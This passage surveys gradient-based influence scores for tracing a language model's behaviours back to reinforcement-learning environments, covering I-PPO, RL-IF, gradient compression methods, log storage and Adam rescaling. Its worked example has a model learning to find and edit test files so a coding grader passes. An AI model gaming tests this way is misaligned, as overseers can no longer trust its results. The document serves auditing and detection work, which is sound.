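Most of the direct evidence on influence scores in reinforcement learning comes from PPO and uses units smaller than an environment. Hu and colleagues, working with games and simulations, score individual records, each containing a situation, the action the agent took, its reward and its advantage. In each round, the current model fills a buffer with records, and the trainer makes many updates on that buffer. The method sums each record's TracIn terms over those updates, using the gradient of a target function instead of that of a test loss.

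Hu and colleagues use two target functions. One is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen situation, as in their driving experiment. The other stands for the agent's success in general:

f = average of (log-probability of the action × its advantage)

This number rises when better-than-expected actions become more likely and worse-than-expected ones less likely. They preferred it to the total reward, which varies a lot between attempts and depends on the policy that collects the data. They take the actions and advantages from the model at the start of the round, so the training buffer also serves as the test set and they don't have to collect more data.

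The records that most reduced this measure of success tended to have wrong advantages. In FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes, some poor moves had high positive advantages and some good moves had negative ones. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the estimates with average results over many attempts. Any errors in the advantage also affect the contribution vector in a gradient log. In PPO, the advantage usually depends on a critic, a second model that predicts future reward. GRPO has no critic, so its errors come mainly from the grader and the small number of attempts in each group.

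Hu and colleagues then used the scores to remove harmful records before each round of updates. Across six games and simulations, this method needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Removing a similar number of records at random generally made training worse. When they trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to produce less toxic text, the method discarded about half of the data and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter. To save time, they used only the gradients at the start of each round in these filtering experiments.

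These results are good evidence that the scores are informative about the next few updates. They are weaker evidence that the scores can trace a behavior discovered much later, because the target was general success and the filter used fresh data. Removing all records with negative scores often gave worse results than removing only some of them, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the effects of individual records don't simply add up. An environment's score is a sum of many such effects, so it may be less reliable than one would expect from the scores of its individual rollouts.

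The method stops at the end of a round because the updated model produces the next buffer by randomly sampling actions, and ordinary gradients can't be traced back through that sampling. Hu and colleagues left GRPO to future work and treated Adam as though it took plain gradient steps. They also acknowledge that their scores can't be clearly interpreted in terms of what would have happened without a given record.

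*Learning from the Right Rollouts* applies a similar idea to reasoning in language models, in a method called I-PPO. The model writes eight answers to each of 64 questions, for a buffer of 512 episodes (the paper's term for rollouts). For each episode, I-PPO calculates the gradient of the complete PPO loss, including the clipped policy term, the critic's prediction error and a bonus for varied output. The episode's score is the dot product of this gradient with the gradient of the ordinary supervised loss on a validation set of worked solutions that people prefer. I-PPO discards episodes with negative scores and weights the others in proportion to their scores, with an average weight of 1.

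The researchers tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, physics and everyday social reasoning. I-PPO did significantly better than its competitors in 36 of 45 comparisons. For example, LLaMA-3-8B answered 68.3% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly after training with I-PPO, compared with 55.7% after PPO. Discarding half of the episodes at random gave worse results, as did dropping the weights. Scoring took an average of 0.12 seconds per episode, but training still finished sooner because the share of discarded episodes grew over time and training stopped when no positive scores remained.

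Among episodes with correct answers, those with negative scores contained flawed reasoning more often than those with positive scores. GPT-4o classified the reasoning and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled episodes. So a dot product can contain information about how the model reached an answer that a grader checking only the result would miss. However, the error estimates come from five runs of each trained model and don't appear to cover the variation between separate training runs, which Nautiyal found to be large under GRPO. I-PPO also needs its validation set during training. It excludes episodes that conflict with a goal chosen in advance, and the experiments don't test whether stored gradients could explain a behavior noticed later.

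### How one environment changes another's rollouts

To put numbers on the earlier example, suppose the file-system environment that helps the model find editable test files moves the parameters by (0.2, 0) in step 1. In step 2, the model edits the tests in a coding task, and the gradient of that rollout's log-probability is (3, 1). The dot product of these vectors is 0.6, so step 1 raised the rollout's log-probability by about 0.6, making the rollout about 1.8 times as likely. The rollout passes the coding grader, and the resulting update moves the parameters by (0.3, 0.1). If the query gradient for the unwanted behavior is (0, 1) in both steps, the file-system environment scores 0 and the coding environment scores 0.1. The scores correctly measure each update's direct effect on the behavior, but neither includes the file-system environment's help in making the rollout more likely.

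An influence score therefore estimates how much the trainer moved the model toward a behavior by reinforcing an environment's rollouts, given the rollouts the model produced. A high score is a good reason to inspect the environment's grader and transcripts. A score near zero shows only that the environment had little direct effect.

If the log contains the compressed gᵢ of individual rollouts, investigators can trace the path back at least partway. They can start with the rollouts that contributed most to the behavior and take the dot product of each gᵢ with earlier contribution vectors, as in the example. The method is only approximate when many updates separate the two, and it can't reveal which rollouts the model would have produced without an environment.

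*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the work on single PPO rounds by estimating this indirect path. It distinguishes two effects of removing a record on the final model. The optimization effect is the change that reaches the final model through later updates if all later data stay the same. The sampling effect arises because the changed model would produce different data. The paper estimates the sampling effect by calculating how the removal would alter the probability of each later record and multiplying that change by the record's gradient.

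They compared the estimates with retraining on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times without each subset, and let the changed model collect new data each time. On Ant, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.191 without the sampling effect and 0.192 with it. On HalfCheetah, it was 0.218 in both cases. In FrozenLake, where they removed single records, including the sampling effect raised the average correlation from 0.46 to 0.69, although the 0.46 has a large standard error of 0.16. The learning rate in FrozenLake was 50 times as high as in the robot simulations, so one record could change the later data more.

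The robot results don't yet justify ignoring the sampling effect. The tests covered only two rounds of training, even the better estimates predicted the effects of removal poorly, and Liu and colleagues say that the sampling effect may matter more in other settings. Removing a whole environment is also a much bigger change than removing some records from one simulation. It could take away a skill that the model needs to discover a trick, and an estimate based on small changes to the recorded rollouts is unlikely to capture that.

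An environment's influence can even pass from one model to the next. OpenAI's account of the goblin habit describes a feedback loop in which model-generated rollouts became supervised training data and made the model still more likely to use the creature words. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used those words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI didn't report how much of the increase came from the reused text. A gradient log of GPT-5.5's training could have helped identify those supervised examples, but the reward that had encouraged the habit acted on earlier models. To trace the habit back to that reward, OpenAI would have needed a record of which model and which environment had produced each example.

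## How can gradients be made small enough to store, and what is lost?

Before compression, each gradient vector in the log has one number per model parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A run of 5,000 steps with up to 64 environments per step would produce up to 320,000 vectors, or about 5 petabytes. The trainer therefore has to make each vector much shorter while preserving its dot products with query gradients that nobody has chosen yet.

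Researchers developed nearly all the methods for compressing gradients for storage on supervised training. The arithmetic is the same for reinforcement learning gradients, but the reported speeds and accuracies may not carry over.

### Random projection

A projection turns a long gradient into a short vector. Each number in the vector is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the gradient. In a random projection, the trainer draws the weights at random, for example +1 or −1 with equal probability, and uses the same weights for the whole run.

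Suppose a contribution vector is (3, 1, 0, 2) and a query gradient is (1, 0, 2, 1). Their dot product is 5. Adding the entries of each vector with the random signs (+, −, +, +) gives 3 − 1 + 0 + 2 = 4 for the first and 1 − 0 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the second. The product of these sums is 16. With the signs (+, +, −, +), the sums are 6 and 0, and their product is 0. Each product is a rough estimate of the dot product, and the average of the two is 8.

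The estimates are rough but unbiased. When the two sums are multiplied out, some terms multiply matching coordinates, such as 3 × 1 for the first coordinate. The coordinate's sign appears twice in such a term and cancels, so these terms always add up to 5. The remaining terms multiply different coordinates and have random signs. They added 11 in the first case and subtracted 5 in the second, and over many sets of signs they average to zero.

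If the short vector contains d sums, the typical error in the dot product is about 1/√d times the product of the two vectors' lengths. Dividing a dot product by both lengths gives the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The typical error in the cosine is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.09 for d = 128, 0.016 for d = 4,096 and 0.004 for d = 65,536. This error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so 4,096 numbers preserve a cosine as well for a model with 100 billion parameters as for one with 100 million.

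This compression relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. As *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) states it, the number of dimensions needed to preserve the distances between vectors grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors, because a larger collection is more likely to contain some whose distances are distorted by chance. Among 320,000 unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers, the highest cosine with a query would be about 0.07 by chance alone, so an investigator who looks for the single most suspicious training step can easily find one that is unrelated to the behavior.

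Adding up scores over the run reduces the relative error if the projection errors differ from step to step. Suppose an environment's contributions all have the same length and a true cosine of 0.005 with the query, which is too small to detect in one step at d = 4,096. Over 5,000 steps, the true cosines add up to 25. If the contributions otherwise point in unrelated directions, the errors largely cancel and add up to only about 1. But if the contribution and the query are identical at every step, the fixed projection repeats the same error, and the total is about 80. An investigator can check for this by scoring the environment twice, once with each half of the stored vector. A large disagreement would mean that the projection is too small for the question.

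In experiments, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) found that random projection preserves useful information about rankings if the projection dimension d is large enough, but that aggressive projection makes the rankings less accurate. In one simulation, reducing d from 150 to 75 visibly increased the scatter in the scores.

### Adding before or after projecting

Projection is linear, so projecting the sum of two gradients gives the same result as projecting each one and then adding. Suppose a second rollout from the same environment has the gradient (1, 2, 1, 0). The two sets of signs above project it to (0, 2). They projected the first rollout's gradient to (4, 6), so the two projections add up to (4, 8). Adding the full gradients first gives (4, 3, 1, 2), which also projects to (4, 8).

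This makes a log much easier to build. If an environment's rollouts are on different processors, each processor can project its own share, and only the short vectors have to be sent between them. The trainer can apply the learning rate and the clipping factor to the short vector afterward. Investigators can add up the stored vectors for an environment's rollouts to get its total, or group environments by supplier, without needing the full gradients. The trainer can also check its bookkeeping by projecting the gradient of the whole batch. The result should equal the sum of the environments' short vectors, apart from rounding errors.

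Some other common operations aren't linear, including scaling each vector to length 1 and rounding each number to a single bit. If the trainer applies one of these to each rollout's gradient, the sum of the results no longer represents the environment, so the trainer has to add up the gradients first.

### TRAK's dense projection

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) made random projection a standard tool for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. It predicts how those outputs would change if the model had been trained on a different subset of the data. It first replaces the model with a linear approximation around its final parameters, so that each training example is represented by a gradient. It then projects these gradients with a matrix of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and applies a formula for logistic regression, a simple type of classifier. The formula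 discounts directions that many training gradients share and gives more weight to examples that the model predicts poorly. Finally, TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero.

A gradient log needs only the projection, because the other steps estimate the effect of retraining rather than how an example moved the parameters in the actual run.

Park and colleagues projected gradients to between 1,000 and 20,000 dimensions. The projection is dense, so every number in the gradient affects every number in the shorter vector. For a model with 300 million parameters and a projection to 1,024 dimensions, the projection matrix would take up more than a terabyte. They avoided storing it by generating each entry with a pseudorandom number generator when they needed it. This was over 200 times faster than their earlier approach of generating the matrix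 in blocks.

The computation needed to project a gradient still grows with the number of parameters and the number of dimensions. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) found that running time rose substantially as the number of dimensions increased, except with its own structured projections, which took the same time at every size. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the number of dimensions is reasonably large, projecting a gradient usually takes more computation than the backward pass that produced it. In its tests, TRAK ran out of memory on models with more than a billion parameters, even on processors with 80 gigabytes.

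### LoGra's two-sided projection

Choe and colleagues avoid most of this work with a method called LoGra. Like the ghost dot-product, it uses the fact that, for one token, each entry in a weight matrix's gradient is one of the layer's inputs multiplied by one of its output derivatives. LoGra first shortens the list of inputs and the list of output derivatives, then multiplies each entry in one short list by each entry in the other.

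In the earlier example, a layer had inputs (1, 2) and output derivatives (3, 1), so its gradient had the entries 3, 1, 6 and 2. Suppose the random signs are (+, −) for the inputs and (+, +) for the output derivatives. The inputs then combine to 1 − 2 = −1 and the derivatives to 3 + 1 = 4, and their product is −4. Projecting the full gradient with the corresponding signs gives 3 + 1 − 6 − 2, which is also −4. For a text with many tokens, LoGra computes this product for each token and adds the products.

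In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoGra might shorten each list to 64 numbers, making the projected gradient a 64 × 64 table of 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices together have about 524,000 entries, while a dense projection of the same layer to 4,096 numbers would need almost 69 billion. For a whole model with 8 billion parameters and a projection size of about 4,000, Choe and colleagues estimate that the matrices take up 1 gigabyte for LoGra and 128 terabytes for a dense projection.

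They implement this with a small add-on to each layer. One fixed matrix shortens the inputs, a small square matrix called the bottleneck comes next, and a second fixed matrix expands the result to the size of the layer's output. The bottleneck contains only zeros, so the add-on doesn't affect the model, but the ordinary backward pass still calculates a gradient for it, which is exactly the layer's projected gradient. This could make it convenient to log environments. If the trainer processes each environment's rollouts as a separate part of the batch, the bottleneck's gradient for that part is already the environment's projected sum, so the individual rollouts don't need to be separated.

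The shortcut makes the dot products less accurate in some cases. If two tokens have identical inputs but unrelated output derivatives, the true cosine between their gradients is zero. A dense projection to 4,096 numbers has a typical error of 0.016, but LoGra compares the output derivatives using only 64 random sums, so its typical error is about 1/√64, or 0.125. Adding up the dot products from many layers reduces the error, since each layer has its own random matrices. Even so, the 1/√d rule isn't guaranteed to hold for a two-sided projection.

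Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text. It logged up to 4,696 tokens per second on one A100 GPU, a rate at which the whole collection takes about 59 hours, and the stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. Answering queries was up to 6,500 times faster than with EK-FAC, a more accurate method that stores no individual gradients and recomputes them for every set of queries. Choe and colleagues say storage, rather than computing time, limited the size of their experiment.

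### Buckets and masks

CountSketch needs less computation than dense projection because each number in the gradient affects only one number in the short vector. It randomly assigns each coordinate a sign and one of d buckets, and the short vector contains the signed total of each bucket. Suppose the first and fourth coordinates of (3, 1, 0, 2) go into one bucket with the signs + and −, and the second and third go into another, both with the sign +. The result is (1, 1). The same assignment turns the query (1, 0, 2, 1) into (0, 2), so the estimated dot product is 2, while the true value is 5. As with dense projection, the errors average out to zero, and more buckets make them smaller because fewer coordinates share a bucket.

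The amount of computation no longer depends on d. For this reason, *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) applies CountSketch to features from a language model's final layer. A dense projection would mix every coordinate of those features into every output.

A related method, TensorSketch, compresses the multiplication tables in a layer's gradient without having to build them in memory. It applies CountSketch separately to the layer's inputs and output derivatives, then combines the two short vectors by convolution to get a CountSketch of the whole table. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) uses TensorSketch during the backward pass. Earlier TracIn software typically computed each example's full gradient before projecting it, which saved storage but did not reduce the memory needed during the computation.

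FactGraSS, a method by Hu, Melkonian and colleagues for the matrix layers of language models, ignores most of the gradient and adds the rest into buckets. It randomly selects some of the layer's inputs and output derivatives, multiplies each selected input by each selected derivative, and compresses the products with a sparse projection like CountSketch. To get 4,096 numbers per layer, it selects 128 inputs and 128 output derivatives, which give 16,384 products to compress.

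On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FactGraSS compressed about 73,800 tokens per second and LoGra about 26,900. The difference was much smaller when Hu, Melkonian and colleagues measured the complete process, including computing and saving the gradients: FactGraSS handled 8,681 tokens per second and LoGra 7,367. Compression takes a fairly small part of the total time with either method, so a developer who already uses LoGra would gain little speed by switching to FactGraSS.

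LoGra and FactGraSS gave similar accuracy on GPT-2, but in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, FactGraSS uses only about 0.1% of the gradient's entries, while LoGra uses all of them. Some tests suggest that ignoring most entries can reduce accuracy. Keeping a random selection of coordinates, without further projection, worked about as well as LoGra on GPT-2, but on a model that generates music it was less than half as accurate as a projection that mixed all the coordinates. FactGraSS was not part of the music test.

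### Low-rank storage and single bits

Another way to save space is to compress the projected gradient a second time. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) approximates LoGra's table for each layer by the multiplication table of two lists, and stores the lists instead. A 64 × 64 table has 4,096 numbers, while its two lists have 128. The method can also use a much larger projection, because a 256 × 256 table has 65,536 numbers but its two lists have only 512.

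This approximation is exact for a single token but loses information for a longer text, because the sum of many multiplication tables is usually not a multiplication table. Adding up the tables from several pairs of lists gives a better approximation but takes more storage. In Li and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, a larger projection with one pair of lists was more accurate than a smaller projection with several.

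They also tested LoRIF on fine-tuning data for OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. With the same projection size, LoRIF used a twentieth of LoGra's storage and cut the time for 1,000 queries from 782 to 36 seconds. To measure quality, they trained the model for one more step on the examples ranked highest for a response and recorded how much more likely the response became. LoRIF scored slightly lower than LoGra at the same projection size. With a larger projection, it scored 1.8 times as high as LoGra and used 40% of the storage. On a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples, LoRIF again scored higher than LoGra and used less storage.

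These savings may be harder to achieve for environments. Li and colleagues compressed the gradients of single examples, but an environment's contribution combines many rollouts, some with positive and some with negative advantages. One pair of lists would probably approximate this sum less well. The trainer would also have to add up the rollouts' gradients before approximating them, since two tables can't be added by adding their lists.

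The most compact method so far stores each value of a projected gradient as a single bit. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), this method was more accurate with 96 kilobytes per example than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF were with 1,536 kilobytes. An uncompressed gradient of the same model, GPT-2, takes up 162 megabytes. However, the comparison used a small model and a small dataset, WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia text.

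### Logging while the model trains

Most of the measurements above come from a separate pass over the data after training. For a reinforcement-learning run, that is possible only if the developer has saved every rollout and enough checkpoints to recompute the gradients. EleutherAI's *Bergson*, an open-source library for tracing model behavior to training data, can store gradients while the model trains. It does this through an addition to Hugging Face's Trainer, a widely used training program, and increases running time by about 17%.

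A 17% overhead would add almost two and a half days on the whole cluster to a two-week run. EleutherAI gives the figure without a model size or projection size, so it is only a rough guide. The overhead could be lower in reinforcement learning, because the trainer also spends time generating and scoring rollouts, which logging doesn't slow down. But splitting each batch by environment could raise it by leaving the processors with smaller, less efficient pieces of work.

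*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that saves one gradient record for each text or, if the user chooses, for each token. Each record has separate sections for the model's modules, such as individual weight matrices, and can also separate the heads of an attention layer, which process the text in parallel. The library compresses the gradients as it collects them, using the numerical precision and the type of projection, TRAK-style or two-sided, that the user chooses. According to EleutherAI's *Bergson Documentation*, the user can later load the records with or without the division into modules.

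Keeping the modules separate lets an investigator see which parts of the model account for a high score, or leave out a part whose gradients turn out to be unreliable. For a log of environments, the trainer would have to add to each record the labels and scaling factors described earlier.

Bergson can also use the program FAISS to search for the training texts most similar to a query. FAISS finds approximate nearest neighbors without comparing the query with every record, which helps with finding individual rollouts in a very large store. It isn't suitable for calculating an environment's influence score, which also depends on the many records with small or negative scores.

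If the user already has a query, Bergson can compute scores immediately and discard the gradients. This requires little storage and no lossy compression but, like the ghost dot-product, works only for behaviors chosen in advance. The library can also collect gradients for only a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional parameters that some developers train instead of the full model. These gradients are far smaller, and if the run trains only the adapter, nothing is lost, because the other parameters don't change.

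### Storage for a full run

A run of 5,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, produces 2.56 million rollouts. At 2,000 tokens per rollout, that is about 5 billion tokens. Each step has at most 64 contribution vectors, which it reaches if every prompt comes from a different environment.

The table gives the size of the log at two bytes per number. The last row is for the uncompressed gradients of a model with 8 billion parameters.

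| Numbers per vector | One vector per environment and step (at most) | One per rollout | One per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.6 GB | 21 GB | 42 TB |
| 126,976 | 81 GB | 650 GB | 1,300 TB |
| 917,504 | 590 GB | 4.7 TB | 9,400 TB |
| 8 billion | 5,100 TB | 41,000 TB | 82 million TB |

The rows differ so much partly because researchers count dimensions in different ways. TRAK's roughly 4,000 numbers cover the whole model, while LoGra and FactGraSS usually keep a set number for each weight matrix. Keeping 1,024 numbers for each of 124 matrices gives a vector of 126,976 numbers, and keeping 4,096 for each of 224 matrices gives 917,504. When two methods are compared "at 4,096 dimensions", it therefore matters whether that means per matrix or for the whole model.

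A developer therefore has enough storage to keep a vector for each environment. Even a vector for each rollout would fit on a few ordinary disks and take up no more space than about two dozen checkpoints of a large model. Only a vector for every token is likely to take up too much space, unless the developer logs only selected steps or uses a small projection.

The learning rate in reinforcement learning can be as low as one millionth, and a small gradient multiplied by such a rate would become zero in a common two-byte format. It is safer to store the gradient without the learning rate and record the rate separately. Quirke and colleagues also warn that the effect of lower precision on accuracy isn't well understood.

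### What nobody can recover later

A log contains nothing about the parameters that the trainer left out. To save time, earlier methods often used only the last layer or the last few, but Choe and colleagues cite two studies which found that a subset of layers doesn't capture an example's full influence. Methods such as LoGra are designed for layers that multiply by a matrix, so the trainer may need to treat other parameters separately, such as those that rescale a layer's values. If a behavior depends mainly on parameters outside the log, every environment may score close to zero. Comparing the total score with the actual change in the behavior would show that something is missing, but not which environment caused the change.

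Projection also permanently discards most directions in parameter space. Many different gradients produce the same short vector, and an investigator can't tell from the log which of them occurred. For example, they can't find out how much an environment changed a particular neuron. They can shorten a dense random projection later by dropping some of its numbers, but they can't lengthen it.

The trainer can choose which directions to keep instead of using random ones. Choe and colleagues kept the directions in which the layer's inputs and output derivatives varied most. These worked better than random directions on two image collections but not on GPT-2, possibly because the implementation wasn't designed for that type of model. Random directions seem safer when the behavior is unknown. A random projection treats all directions alike, whereas selection would entirely remove a direction in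 which most training data hardly vary, and a rare behavior might depend on that direction.

A log kept per environment or rollout can't show which tokens mattered. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, then tried to find the documents behind each fact. The evidence was usually in a few tokens of a document, and averaging over all its tokens obscured it. In one test with plain dot products, averaging found 1% of the right documents, while using just the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document found 30%. Changing the loss as well, so that tokens the model already predicted confidently kept a large gradient, raised this to 100%.

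Those changes help find the document that contains a fact, while the sum over all tokens measures the document's push on the parameters, which is what a gradient log is for. A developer who keeps the transcripts can partly make up for the per-token detail that the sum loses. If the log points to a few hundred suspicious rollouts, the developer can recompute their gradients token by token from a nearby checkpoint, without having stored all 5 billion.

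The easiest loss to avoid is that of the projection itself. A query gradient must go through the same random projection as the stored vectors, because its dot product with vectors from a different one is just noise. Programs such as TRAK's generate the random weights when they need them, so the only record of the projection may be the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. If the developer loses the seed, they can still compare the stored vectors with one another, but not with any new query.

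The random seed alone may not be enough to recreate a projection. In the software for *Uncovering Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2023), each GPU thread derives its own seed from a global one, so the projection also depends on how the program divides up the work. A later version of such a program, or a different order of the model's parameters, could produce a different projection from the same seed. With LoGra, the developer can save the projection matrices themselves, which take up about a gigabyte. For a dense projection, the developer should archive the code along with the seed, and save one full gradient and its projected vector. Projecting that gradient again before the first query would show whether the code still reproduces the old projection.

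## How do the optimizer and later training change an early contribution?

The influence scores so far treat a parameter update as the gradient times the learning rate, but the Adam optimizer first rescales each coordinate of the gradient by a different factor. The scores also count an environment's full contribution even if later training undoes most of it. An investigator can correct for both effects, but not with a log that contains only one raw gradient per environment.

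### Adam's rescaling

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. If g is a parameter's gradient in the current step, Adam updates the averages and then moves the parameter:

m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

parameter change = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

The first average, m, is the momentum, which tracks the gradient's recent direction. The second, v, tracks the gradient's squared size, so √v is roughly its typical size. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Most implementations also correct for both averages starting at zero. With that correction, the first step moves every parameter by about the learning rate, whether its gradient is 5 or 0.0005.

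A ranking based on raw gradients can therefore be wrong. Suppose environment A's gradient is (5, 0), environment B's is (0, 0.1), and the query gradient is (1, 1). The dot products with the query gradient are 5 and 0.1, so A seems 50 times as influential as B. But if Adam divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, A moves the parameters by (0.5, 0) and B by (0, 1), ignoring momentum and the learning rate. The dot products are then 0.5 and 1, so B has twice the effect of A.

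B gains because its gradient falls on a parameter whose gradients are usually tiny, and Adam scales those up. A rare behavior could well depend on such parameters, since most of the training data would produce only small gradients on them.

Momentum spreads the effect of a gradient over time. With β₁ = 0.9, a gradient has 10% of its weight in its own step, 9% in the next, and 8.1% in the one after, and it takes seven steps to deliver half of the total. An environment can therefore keep moving the parameters in steps whose batches contain none of its rollouts. An investigator can account for this by calculating a separate momentum for each environment from the logged gradients. These add up to the optimizer's real m, and the calculation also works on compressed vectors because it is linear.

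The average of squares is harder to divide between environments. If A's gradient for a parameter is 3 and B's is 4, the square of their sum is 49, but their separate squares add up to 25. If B's is −4, the square of the sum is 1. Each environment therefore affects how far the other's gradient moves the parameter, and the effect lasts for roughly 20 steps when β₂ is 0.95 and 1,000 steps when it is 0.999. The practical solution is to use √v from the actual run for every environment. The score then measures what an environment's gradient did given that √v, and leaves out how the environment changed the size of other environments' steps.

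AdamW, a common variant of Adam, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step (weight decay). This change doesn't come from any environment, so it needs its own entry in the log. Otherwise, the environments' scores won't add up to the total change in the behavior.

### Rescaling a compressed gradient

Adam's rescaling is difficult to apply after gradients have been compressed. If a projection adds the two coordinates in the example, A's gradient becomes 5 and B's becomes 0.1. Someone who sees only the 5 can't tell whether to divide it by 10 or by 0.1.

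The trainer can avoid this by dividing the full gradient by √v before compressing it. But LoGra's shortcut requires each entry of the gradient to be the product of one number from each of two short lists, and dividing each entry by a different number destroys that structure. The trainer would then have to form the full gradient for each environment, which takes more memory and computing time.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) presents a library that captures gradients from existing training loops, including those for reinforcement learning. It can convert an example's gradient into the update that Adam would have made if that gradient had been the entire batch. This conversion needs the optimizer state from just before the step. Adding these updates together overcounts momentum, because each one includes all the momentum from earlier steps. With 20 environments, the total would include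 that earlier momentum 20 times.

An investigator can also divide the query gradient instead of the logged gradients, which gives the same dot product. In the example, the query (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 10), and its dot products with the raw gradients (5, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 0.5 and 1, as before. The investigator then projects the rescaled query and compares it with the log. This requires only v from a nearby step. For a model with 8 billion parameters, v takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. Trainers normally save it with each checkpoint so they can resume an interrupted run.

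But this can make the projection much less accurate. The typical error grows with the lengths of the two vectors. The rescaled query is about seven times as long as the original, and A's raw gradient is ten times as long as its rescaled one. With a projection to 4,096 numbers, the typical error in A's score would be about 0.8, which is larger than the score itself. If the trainer had divided the gradient before projecting it, the error would be about 0.01. Real gradients may be less extreme, but a developer should test the difference on a small run before rescaling the query to save resources.

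### In-Run Data Shapley with Adam

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* adapts the in-run method to Adam. The original version considers the update each subset of a batch would have caused. With Adam, that update also depends on the running averages, which would be different if earlier batches had been different. The paper therefore makes the fixed-state assumption that every hypothetical subset starts with the averages from the actual run and only the current gradient varies.

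Dividing by √v also complicates the ghost dot-product, because v contains the square of the current gradient. The paper's linearized ghost approximation replaces 1/(√v + ε) with a straight-line approximation around the previous step's v. It then multiplies out the formula and discards every term that contains a square or higher power of the current gradient, including the correction that the straight-line approximation added. The remaining calculation divides the example's gradient by the previous step's √v, multiplies it by a constant, and takes the dot product with the validation gradient. A second term accounts for old momentum. It is the same for all examples in a batch, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but including it in every score would count it repeatedly.

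On GPT-2, training with these scores processed 87.85 examples per second, about 95% of the 92.41 processed without them, and used almost no extra memory. Computing a separate Adam update for each example cut the speed to 25.58 examples per second and took two and a half times as much memory.

The paper's correlations range from 0.058 to more than 0.99 because they come from different experiments:

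- **0.058** compares two optimizers rather than two scoring methods. The researchers estimated each example's value by retraining on random subsets, once with plain gradient steps and once with Adam. The two sets of values were almost unrelated. This suggests that an example's influence depends heavily on the optimizer, although random error in the retraining estimates would also lower the correlation.
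- **0.11** is the correlation reported for scores that assume plain gradient steps when the model actually trains with Adam. The paper describes the comparison inconsistently, in one place as a test against real effects under Adam and in another as a comparison of scores from two separate runs.
- **0.74** appears in the introduction as the correlation between plain-gradient scores and real effects under Adam. The results section gives 0.84 for what seems to be the same test.
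- **Over 0.99** is the result for the Adam-aware scores in that test, where the researchers applied one Adam update at a time and measured the actual change in loss.

The one-step test, which is the most informative for a gradient log, suggests that raw dot products are usable but clearly worse than rescaled ones. It doesn't show whether either kind of score predicts the state of the model many steps later. The linearized approximation had a correlation of 0.98 with the full Adam-aware calculation, but only 0.75 in the first ten steps, when Adam's averages are least settled.

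The rescaling made a large difference when the researchers tried to trace a paraphrase to its source. They trained an 82-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, paraphrased a training text, and ranked about 1,000 training texts by their influence on the paraphrase. The original had an average rank of 6.6 with Adam-aware scores and 150 with plain-gradient scores. For heavier paraphrases, the average ranks were 97 and 193. These results are a reason to save √v in the log, although the experiments all used supervised training and the method still needs its validation text during the training run.

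### What later steps do to an earlier change

An influence score measures how much an environment pushed a behavior up during training. A developer may also want to know how much of that push remains in the finished model. Researchers measure this with the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which is the difference between the final model's behavior and the behavior it would have had if the trainer had left out one contribution at one step, then continued with the same batches in the same order.

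In reinforcement learning, "the same batches" has to mean the same rollouts, so the measure captures what *RL-IF* calls the optimization effect but not the sampling effect.

Suppose that leaving out the contribution vector a creates a second model whose parameters differ from the real model's by a. In the next step, both models train on the same batch, but from slightly different points, so their gradients differ. Let H be the Hessian of the training loss on that batch. (In the second-order score described earlier, H belonged to the measure of behavior instead.) The two loss gradients differ by approximately Ha. The trainer subtracts the learning rate η times the loss gradient, so the new difference between the models is

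a − ηHa = (I − ηH)a

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the difference by another factor of this kind. If a entered the run at step s and training ended with step T, the effect on the final behavior is approximately

q · (I − η_T H_T) … (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) a

Here q is the query gradient of the final model, and each factor uses the learning rate and Hessian of its own step.

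With a single parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 4, the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. A change of 0.2 shrinks to 0.12 in one step and to about 0.016 after five. The change stays at 0.2 if the curvature is zero, and later steps enlarge it if the curvature is negative.

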